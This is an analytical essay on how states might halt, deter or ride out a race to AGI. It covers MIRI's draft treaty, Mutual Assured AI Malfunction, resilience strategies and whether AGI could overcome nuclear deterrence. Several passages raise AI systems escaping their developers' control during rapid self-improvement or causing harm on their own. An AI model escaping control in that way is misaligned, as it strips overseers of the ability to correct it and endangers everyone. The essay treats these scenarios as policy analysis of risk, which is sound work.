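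In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought published William MacAskill's proposal for a one-month halt. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development when a panel of experts judged that AI was about to speed up technological progress enormously. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to a convention, which would draft treaties on issues including AI, new weapons and the resources of space. A country more than a month ahead would keep its lead, and MacAskill hopes that rivals included in the convention would be less inclined to steal American models or attack American data centres.

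The pause ends after a month unless the convention extends it, whether or not anyone has learned to control AI. The pause could calm fears at a critical moment, but it might strengthen the incentive to race beforehand. Governments that thought better AI would give them more bargaining power at the convention would have a reason to arrive with the most advanced systems they could build. MacAskill expects the United States would probably still make the main decisions there, because a plan that gave other countries more power would be less politically feasible.

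### Would a halt freeze the ranking of states?

Countries that are behind may see a moratorium as a way for the leaders to keep their position. There is a good deal of truth in this under MIRI's terms. American and Chinese companies could keep running models they had trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while a country without such a model could not train one. Both the United States and China would have to approve any sale of chip-making equipment, even between members, so a country that joined without a chip industry might never get one.

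The effect is less clear between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback of their plan. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would accept Plan A partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Under MIRI's draft, American companies could keep using better models than China had built, so the two countries would not be truly tied. But the draft would stop the American lead from becoming decisive, which is what Beijing has most reason to fear.

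If only the United States and China have a realistic chance of reaching superintelligence first, a race is likely to leave other countries further behind, and perhaps at the winner's mercy. A halt on AI would leave those countries free to grow richer, arm themselves and form alliances. It would remove one way for a weaker state to overtake a stronger one, but few states could have used it anyway.

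The complaint about who makes the rules is harder to answer. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that a real agreement limits what powerful states can do, and that other nations would be reluctant to sign one that merely gave the United States and China a way to use brute force. An earlier version of MIRI's treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave other countries more power. Its council had 15 members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and decided most questions by majority vote. The November 2025 version replaced this with two countries that each hold a veto. Scher and colleagues say that a small council can respond faster. Speed is an advantage when the technology changes every few months, but nearly two hundred governments would be asked to give up AGI on terms set by the two that came closest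 to it.

In return, Plan A offers other states data centres on their territory, use of the most advanced systems and a share of the wealth that AI creates. They would still have little say over the rules. A moratorium could offer similar benefits, though there would be less new wealth to share.

### What the world would forgo

A long halt would delay whatever more capable AI could do for medicine, science and living standards. Scher and colleagues admit this, along with heavy costs to industry and financial markets. The exemptions for medicine and science would preserve some benefits, but not those that depend on a general system able to work across many fields. People who died in the meantime from diseases that AI could have cured would never receive the delayed benefits.

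Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far more than governments accept from nuclear power or any other technology. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least that probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If the risk is that high, a delay of some decades is reasonable, though somebody who put it at one in ten thousand could reasonably reject such a delay. Scher and colleagues accept that a shorter halt of perhaps five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they are not confident it would be enough.

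Delay also has dangers. An Astral Codex Ten post points out that AI might help prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and that those risks build up while the world waits. It concludes that a delay should last decades at most.

A halt that holds back cures and economic growth also adds to the incentive to race, because governments will face pressure at home to leave it even when they have no wish to dominate anyone. Plan A would reduce that pressure by letting AI improve. But rapid growth could upset the balance of power. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to the Chinese one in ten years. The plan would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all sides could monitor.

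Plan A would also bring both countries much closer to superintelligence. A government that withdrew in the late 2030s would already have systems as able as the most brilliant people, and would need far less time to reach superintelligence than one leaving MIRI's agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the planners, suggested ways to make this progress reversible in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each side could have a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the centres could be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could then destroy the other's new computing power without attacking its homeland.

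## The case for deterrence and resilience instead of a halt

Some writers think a race to AGI is dangerous but would not rely on a treaty to stop it. They would let AI development continue while states protect themselves, either by threatening to disable a rival's most dangerous projects or by making their own countries hard to defeat. The two approaches can conflict, because threats of sabotage work only while AI projects are vulnerable.

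### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into lasting dominance. A government that knew this would expect its own bid for dominance to fail and would have less reason to try. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

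Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, break the reasoning into steps. Superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else. China would rather risk a war than let the United States have that power, so it threatens to attack American AI projects. The United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China, so it holds back or negotiates. If China took the lead, the same logic would apply with the countries swapped. Both countries end up with limited AI development and no war.

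The threatened attacks escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and then wider hostilities. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that such attacks are feasible because advanced AI needs billions of dollars of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to accept inspections, discuss which projects would provoke an attack, and avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look like a drastic escalation.

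The main example in *Superintelligence Strategy* of a project worth attacking is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human help. A state could still build AGI and use it to write software, run factories or advise generals, provided it did not use it to design its successors. The paper also recommends staying competitive in AI. So MAIM does not change most of a state's reasons to seek AGI, and mainly reduces the temptation to go on from AGI to superintelligence. It could also reduce fear, because a government that can disable a rival's project does not have to stay ahead of it. *Against racing to AGI* therefore classes MAIM as a mutual slowdown rather than a form of racing.

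### Seeing the line and knowing when a rival crosses it

Wildeford and Delaney think AI development has no equivalent to a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. A company might let AI do half of its research, then three-quarters, then nearly all of it, without ever giving a rival an obvious moment to strike. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), adds that a model trained to program well will probably also be better at AI research, even if its developers didn't intend that. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it considerably more capable after training. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to assess what a company's models can do and how much of its research they are doing.

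Abecassis also thinks that a recursion is a very late point at which to intervene, and that one might run too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence. They add that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept, however, that "AGI" would be too vague a trigger.

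That example supports their argument less than it seems to. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy, from the 2018 nuclear posture review, as evidence against MAIM, because China may not dare to launch a cyberattack on American data centres if a large enough one might bring nuclear retaliation. A blackout is also obvious to everyone, while a recursion would take place inside a company's computers. An attacker can respect a vague limit on damage, but such a limit does not help the defender work out whether a rival has started a recursion.

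Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to MAIM, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, is this lack of visibility. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any superintelligence race would have the same problem. They are partly right, because governments would fear hidden progress with or without a deterrence policy. But under MAIM, governments threaten in advance to act on that fear, and a government that has made such a threat will find it harder to wait for better intelligence about a rival's progress.

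RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in a passage Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and a mistake about what a rival was building could start a war.

### Would the threat stop anyone?

The RAND critics also doubt that either country could carry out the threat. They argue that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it, because developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises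 Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on more slowly. He admits that the sample is small, and players may behave differently from governments.

Delay could still matter. If China is about six months behind, as Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025, a six-month setback to the American project would erase its lead. Repeated sabotage might therefore keep either country from dominating while both continued to develop AI. But both would have to keep racing, since neither could count on the next attack working.

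Another of the RAND objections is that the threat of sabotage gives a government little incentive to stop its project, since it loses the project whether it stops or a rival destroys it. Suppose a government thinks superintelligence is worth a hundred times what the project costs. If it has only the project to lose, and weighs gains and losses evenly, continuing is worthwhile until the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 99 per cent. A cautious government would stop at a lower risk of sabotage, and Abecassis notes that states are often averse to risk. The danger of a wider war would also deter it, but peace would then depend on a threat to punish the country as well as obstruct the project, and punishment is more likely to escalate.

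Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to build superintelligence at any cost. Such a government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused all talks and inspections, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions. Slowing the project and giving rivals warning are real benefits, but neither makes superintelligence less attractive to the government pursuing it.

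Protecting AI projects could also make matters worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if the projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A government under threat also has a reason to hurry because, as the RAND critics argue, a state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it.

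Rivals may also disagree about who the aggressor is, because one would be bombing a data centre to stop the other from training a large model, which is normal business. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this view to change as officials grasp the stakes. They argue that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is a form of self-defence. Their argument is persuasive if one country is clearly seeking dominance, but in a race driven by fear, each government would say that its own superintelligence was for self-defence too.

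### When governments might attack

Leaders have so far had little reason to carry out such attacks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the political conditions that push states towards preventive war and apply them to three scenarios involving AGI. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

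The revised version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the danger of preventive attack is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last.

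These are judgements about events with no precedent, so they cannot show how low the probability is. If they are right, racing is less likely to end in war than Katzke and Futerman feared. But MAIM would also deter less, because governments would be unlikely to carry out its threat.

The finding about monopolies points to a danger that MAIM does not address well. MAIM relies on the trailing state being able to attack the leader's project, but a state that had already built AGI might attack a rival that was catching up. It would know that the technology worked and might have new weapons to use. Coming second could then be more dangerous than never reaching AGI, at least if the second state was visibly close.

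Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AGI could be may make leaders more willing to attack, but keeping them ignorant is hard to defend. MAIM cannot avoid this problem, because a government that does not expect AGI to matter will neither threaten an attack nor take a threat seriously. Supporters of a moratorium also have to persuade leaders that the technology is powerful, but they can offer an alternative to attacking.

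### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", much sooner in some fields than in others, rather than from the sudden leap on which MAIM depends. Scientists will still have to validate discoveries and factories will have to make new products, so many gains will take years to become usable power. There would be no single moment when a country could impose its will on the rest.

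What worries him more is a series of smaller dangers, such as terrorists designing a pathogen, hackers attacking essential services, or AI models causing harm on their own. The United States and China could not remove these dangers by attacking each other's data centres. He proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which has four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The two countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest they want to subjugate others.
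- **Intelligence.** Each would learn as much as possible about AI programmes abroad and watch for misuse and loss of control.
- **Continued investment.** The United States would keep developing and adopting AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
- **Resilience.** It would disperse, conceal and protect its AI infrastructure, strengthen cybersecurity, and prepare society to keep working through disruption.

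Mazarr thinks resilience matters most. He argues that nuclear deterrence worked in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM relies on the constant possibility of a first strike. He wants each country to be able to absorb an attack and retaliate by a range of means, so that nobody could expect an attack to go unpunished.

Resilience would weaken the part of the incentive that comes from fear. Jervis argued that if a state could survive a rival's cheating, it can wait and see what the rival does. A country whose power grid, armed forces and government could withstand a more advanced opponent would lose less by coming second. An ambitious government would also gain less from coming first if all its rivals were hard to coerce.

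But the continued investment Mazarr calls for would have the opposite effect. Neither country can measure the other's AI accurately, so a cautious planner who wants to stay even will aim to be ahead. If both do this, they will race even if neither wants to dominate. A moratorium would at least give them a shared upper limit.

Mazarr's argument that progress will be uneven is also less reassuring than he suggests, because a country does not need to lead in every field to frighten its rivals. A large advantage in finding submarines or breaking into military networks might be enough, depending on how well nuclear forces could survive it. Software can also spread much faster than manufactured goods. Mazarr is more convincing when he says that perceptions matter. He observes that neither government seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat, but concedes that this could change if a clear threshold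 appeared.

A state cannot easily reassure its rivals while hiding its AI projects from them. A Chinese official who saw the United States concealing and fortifying its data centres might conclude that it was preparing a bid for dominance. The United States would also remove the vulnerability that, under MAIM, lets other states tolerate its projects. If the two countries later agreed to a moratorium, inspectors would have to find chips that both governments had spent years dispersing and hiding.

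### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race. They propose a strategy for the United States to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to keep its options open afterwards, without trying to win that race or slow progress towards AGI.

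Like Mazarr, they borrow from the ways the superpowers made their nuclear rivalry more stable. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons as rivals developed those weapons. A rival that reached AGI first would then find it harder to turn its lead into a successful attack.

An anonymous commentary, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes the plan in more detail. According to it, Frelinger and Mueller object that a sprint to AGI depends on five assumptions:

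- The United States will get there first.
- The benefits will come quickly.
- Rivals will not attack beforehand.
- The advantage will last.
- Society will cope with the disruption.

Even if the five assumptions were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be only about one in three. Under Rideout, the United States could do reasonably well even if several of them were wrong.

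The commentary also says that Frelinger and Mueller reject large-scale attacks on AI infrastructure because these could cause catastrophic escalation. They propose a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a national intelligence centre to look for dangerous military uses of AI. The commentary finds a contradiction, because Frelinger and Mueller doubt that governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI but expect the intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses in time.

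For many weapons the contradiction is smaller than it looks. States have to test, produce and deploy a new missile or submarine detector, which gives spies more to see than an improvement in a model does, although a new cyberweapon may leave no such evidence.

A harder objection is that AI might improve itself faster than anyone could build defences. The commentary argues that riding out the transition could then "merely postpone strategic irrelevance". Neither Rideout nor Mazarr's plan deals well with that case. Frelinger and Mueller can reply that nobody knows whether it will happen, and that better defences would be useful in many other cases. The commentary also questions the claim that the strategy would be fairly cheap, since protecting data centres, keeping spare capacity and founding new agencies would take money and engineers away from AI development.

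Rideout would reduce a state's reason to hurry more than its reason to build AGI. If defenders could keep up, a few months' lead would be worth less, and a government could spend more time on safety. It would still want AGI for its economy and armed forces, and would need advanced AI to build some of the countermeasures. A separate RAND paper suggests that if damaging AI incidents become common, countries may also gain an advantage by managing AI risks well. On that view, a country that came second but suffered fewer disasters might do better than the country that came first, which is another reason not to rush.

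Resilience would not protect anyone from a superintelligence that escapes control. Mazarr includes research on controlling AI in his idea of resilience, and a country with good backups and secure networks would cope better with a limited accident. But if a rival lost control of a system more capable than every government, protecting American power stations against ordinary cyberattacks would offer little protection. MAIM at least gives governments a way to try to stop such a project before it finishes. People who consider the risk of losing control high therefore have a strong reason to prefer MAIM or a moratorium to resilience alone.

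### Sabotage as a way to enforce a moratorium

Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as a possible route to a binding agreement. A wary government would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless it could detect and stop violations. If each country could disable the other's forbidden projects, a violator would have less chance of benefiting from them. Deterrence could begin with espionage and threats, and governments could later also inspect data centres and check where chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivalry to push states towards these measures, since few would accept inspectors without a strong reason.

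Abecassis agrees that force might help to enforce a halt, but wants to draw the line much earlier. He suggests limits on making advanced chips or on gathering many of them in data centres, which would prevent anyone from developing the most advanced AI. Outsiders can see a chip factory more easily than a change in how a company does its research, though monitoring has its own problems. Because an earlier line leaves more time to respond to a breakout, sabotage that only delays a programme would be more useful than it is under MAIM.

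MIRI's draft treaty, which Abecassis helped write, allows attacks on forbidden projects as a last resort. Governments that joined such a treaty would have agreed on the limits in advance, and inspectors could produce evidence of violations. Under MAIM without inspections, a government would decide for itself that a rival's AI had become too capable, and would probably keep much of its evidence secret to protect its spies. Other countries would struggle to tell whether the attacker was enforcing a rule or crippling a competitor.

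Threats could also make inspections harder to get. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspectors to detect. It could threaten civilian industries instead, but states resist blackmail, and nobody should simply trust openness obtained that way. A country that revealed where its chips were would also give a potential attacker a list of targets. The country might reasonably hide some chips in case the agreement failed, and if inspectors found them, the chips would look like the start of a secret AGI programme.

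Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might refuse to live under threats of attack on its AI. It could promise massive retaliation for any such attack, fortify its data centres and make its progress hard for rivals to judge. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear lines and agreed steps of escalation. The strategy would keep an American victory possible, and China would have good reason to copy it. If China did, a moratorium would have to begin with both countries undoing their preparations against each other.

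Abecassis suggests that threats might work better alongside assurances and a share in AI's benefits. For threats to work, a government must expect better treatment if it complies than if it cheats. If a rival might sabotage its laboratories even while it kept to the agreement, the government would have little to lose by starting a secret programme.

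## Whether AGI would let one state dominate the others, including nuclear powers

The case for racing and the case for sabotage both assume that AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined it as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". A country could become much richer than its rivals and still fall far short of that. Sceptics doubt that any state would get far enough ahead, or that even a long lead would overcome a rival's nuclear weapons.

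### Why a lead might not last

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. Progress may be smooth enough that a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The first state to reach AGI could then gain little unless its rivals were far behind. People who want to race seem to assume instead that one particular level gives whoever reaches it power over everyone still on the level below.

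Long leads are hard to build because each advance takes the leader more resources than it takes followers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, who point to diminishing returns from adding computing power and data. Followers can copy methods that already work. They can also train a model on the answers of a better one (distillation), which requires only ordinary customer access.

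A state that is behind can also steal the leader's model. *Against racing to AGI* uses a five-level scale of computer security, on which only the top level would stop a determined operation by a well-resourced state. It put AI companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025 and said that no quick fix would get them to level 4 or 5. That rating is probably out of date, because companies have had over a year to improve and AI may help them find their own weaknesses. But if a spy can copy a model's trained parameters, a single theft can still erase a lead that took years of research.

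Stealing the model would not make the two countries equal, though. The thief needs engineers who can use and improve the model, and chips to run it on. A leader with five times as many chips could run five times as many copies of the same model, and use them for research or for breaking into networks. Espionage therefore reduces a lead in software much more than a lead in hardware.

To dominate other states, a country would also have to turn its lead in AI into military strength. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied the history of earlier general-purpose technologies and judged it rather unlikely that AI would bring quick military dominance. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Even if AGI devised a brilliant way for drones to fight in swarms, someone would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small questions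 about production, and reorganise and train the armed forces around the new weapon. The people making these decisions have conflicting interests and private information, which more intelligence does not remove. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever country uses AGI to make its arms industry radically more efficient, which he regards as mostly a test of politics and organisation.

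This argument is convincing for ships, missiles and drones, but less so for cyber operations and intelligence analysis, which run on computers that governments already own. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would weaken the argument further if they worked as he expected, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that robotics has advanced more slowly than the rest of AI.

### Why a lead might grow instead

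Bostrom argued that whether one project could get far ahead of the others depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, compared with the gap between the leader and the runner-up. A rival six months behind could compete throughout a ten-year transition, but if the transition took six weeks, the leader would finish before the rival began.

The transition might be quick if AI systems kept building better successors. *Against racing to AGI* allows that better algorithms could sustain this loop even if more chips and data brought diminishing returns, though each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

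Until recently there was little direct evidence about any of this. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks studying internal data on Anthropic's models, computing and workforce, and had interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they were confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

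Estimates of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up are very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check METR's judgement. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

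METR compared Anthropic with its own past, which provides little evidence of how far apart countries are. An American developer six months ahead of a Chinese one might double its pace. If the Chinese developer does the same six months later, it stays six months behind, but those six months now represent a year of progress at the old rate. If the Chinese developer never speeds up, after one year the gap has grown from half a year of progress at the old rate to a year and a half. The lead compounds only in the second case. Determining which case applies would require similar access to laboratories in China, which METR did not have.

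Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, part of Anthropic's lead consists of knowledge that a competitor could use as soon as it found out, as the sceptics would predict. METR's work adds to the evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but it doesn't show whether the leader would keep the benefit. A doubling of pace is also still far from the leap in a few weeks that would settle a race.

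Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have another answer to the compounding argument, which is that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage from AI only if it controls the AI. The faster AI improves itself, the more likely its developers are to lose control of it, so the leading country might finish first and hold no advantage at all. This is a good reason for a government not to want a very fast race.

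### What a nuclear arsenal protects

If one state got far ahead in AGI, its main rivals would still have nuclear weapons, but those weapons might no longer protect them. They do now because of second-strike capability, the ability to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that nuclear weapons are revolutionary because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

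Fearon illustrates this with North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population less than half of South Korea's and 7 per cent of the United States'. Before 1945 such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless allied with another. With nuclear weapons it is quite secure against invasion. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) note that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States struggles to get its way with either. If AGI made one country's economy vastly larger than its rivals', that alone would not let it conquer a nuclear power.

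Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will bid very high, even if its army is losing, so a stronger rival with less at stake will usually drop out first.

To escape this auction, a state would have to destroy its rival's weapons before the rival could use them, block the launch order, or stop the missiles in flight.

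### Whether AGI could disarm a nuclear power

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and the little noise they make fades into the background. Sam Winter-Levy said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so quiet they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint traces from many kinds of sensor and pick out patterns that human analysts miss. But a state would still have to put an enormous number of sensors in the sea, some of them in contested waters, and the other navy could jam or mislead them. A single missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. The United States has particular reason to worry about submarine detection, because it keeps a much larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does.

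Russia and China rely more on missiles that travel by road, and these look more exposed. Armed forces already collect far more satellite images and intercepted signals than people can read, and AI is good at sorting through such material. Winter-Levy thinks it could make the area an attacker has to search orders of magnitude smaller. The defender can enlarge the area again with decoys, camouflage and faster vehicles, which are cheap and do not require AI nearly as good as the attacker's.

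Missile defence has to work in less than 30 minutes against objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help to predict their paths and tell real warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn the difference from data that the other side hides and may falsify. Decoys are also often much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but would not stop Russia's, could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. A perfect shield would also give rivals a reason to find other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, and Fearon notes that worry about American missile defences seems to have been one reason.

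The vulnerability of command systems is the hardest to judge from outside. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres under solid rock, where even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon might not reach them, so knowing their location may not help an attacker. Communications networks are more vulnerable. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and suggests they could give an attacker time to strike the weapons themselves. States protect these networks by keeping backups and disconnecting important parts from outside systems. Some have also planned for the loss of their government. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for that event, so cutting off the government would not necessarily prevent retaliation.

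Fearon's main argument is that a disarming attack consists of thousands of uncertain steps, which must all succeed together, the first time, against an enemy that is trying to make them fail. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 independent targets has only about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 per cent per target, there is nearly a one in ten chance that something survives. Real failures would not be independent, since one bad assumption could ruin the whole attack, but that makes planning harder. The attacker cannot rehearse against the real targets, so it cannot know whether its estimate of 99.9 per cent is right.

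Fearon reports that Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks combining all the sensor data may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could do it reliably, however good its software. Fearon and Winter-Levy are a little more cautious, and their argument does not depend on Geist being right.

### Can anyone say what a superintelligence could not do?

All these countermeasures are designed against methods that people have already thought of. Rendall and colleagues object that a superintelligence might find others. They suggest that humans speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. They also object to Fearon's doubts about whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence, because a threat that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable.

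Fearon thinks there are limits to what AGI could do, though he accepts that they are loose. AGI will not travel faster than light. It cannot predict which way an army will attack before the order goes out if the general decides by tossing a coin. It cannot forecast events that depend on vast amounts of information nobody has, such as whether two countries will be at war in a given year. Fearon admits that he has no answer if AGI could brainwash the officers in charge of the weapons, though he adds that nuclear war might not then be among the world's five worst problems.

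Choosing a launcher's route by coin flip is less of an obstacle than it sounds, since an attacker that could watch every road would not need to predict the route. The better reply to Rendall and colleagues is that if a new idea requires new sensors or weapons, somebody has to build them in large numbers, and rivals will probably notice. An idea that needed only software would be much more worrying. Such an idea may be possible, but no one has shown that it is likely.

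Fearon also argues that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing for it would make little sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough to trust even one's own government with it. The only rational policy would be to stop all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. Advocates of racing seldom discuss this point. Their case needs AGI to be powerful enough to defeat a nuclear arsenal but controllable enough for an elected government to hold safely. That combination is possible, and Aschenbrenner expects it, but it is much narrower than talk of godlike machines suggests.

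Other writers fall in between. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large technological lead would probably make a disarming strike possible, but that its success would be too uncertain to justify launching one unprovoked. Pimpale (2026) is more worried in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, pointing out that military planners have long considered attacks on enemy arsenals and that a successful surprise attack could begin and end a war between great powers within hours.

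### Power short of a perfect first strike

A state might gain a great deal from threatening an attack, even if it could do no more than threaten. An attack that destroyed 90 per cent of 300 missiles would leave 30, and one that destroyed 99 per cent would leave three. Many academics think the difference hardly matters, because no political aim is worth losing even a few cities. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, a view known as damage limitation. Winter-Levy says that how much damage is unacceptable is a political question that is hard to answer in advance.

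If AGI cut the number of enemy missiles that would survive a country's first strike from 30 to three, its leaders might become bolder even if they never attacked. They could take greater risks in a crisis, which Fearon models as an auction, and their rival would know it. That might change the outcome of a crisis over Taiwan, but it would be much less likely to make Beijing or Washington accept foreign rule.

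*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises the possibility that a leading state might avoid nuclear retaliation by taking power from its rival in steps too small to be worth a nuclear war, or by using very persuasive AI to talk the rival's leaders out of retaliating. Winter-Levy answers that sanctions, hacking and propaganda have a very poor record against nuclear-armed governments on matters they care about. That record comes from ordinary hacking and propaganda, so it is weaker evidence about a superintelligence than about the AI of the next few years.

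Fearon expects that the first army to use AGI well in a conventional war would win some marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that once several countries had AGI, it would favour defenders, because attackers would have to cross open ground in front of better sensors and more accurate weapons.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, however, so Fearon's argument applies to them only if a nuclear ally is willing to take risks on their behalf. A great power with AGI could be far more dangerous to them than to Russia or China, and it might dominate a large part of the world without dominating all of it.

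A state that could dominate others might not choose to. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to subdue the Soviet Union, and that it later lost to much weaker enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan. These examples show that technical superiority does not automatically make opponents obey. The nuclear monopoly is the weaker example, because the United States had very few bombs in the first years of the monopoly and could not have been sure of winning with them. In any case, the governments in Moscow and Beijing are unlikely to stake their survival on American self-restraint.

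### Windows of vulnerability

Most of the sceptics' case depends on states having time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened states adapt. Deterrence holds if they keep up, but if they fall behind for a while, one side's forces are more exposed than usual.

From about the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, because it would have had to destroy the other Soviet nuclear weapons at the same moment. Still, the Soviet navy took years to fix the problem, when technology moved far more slowly than AI does now.

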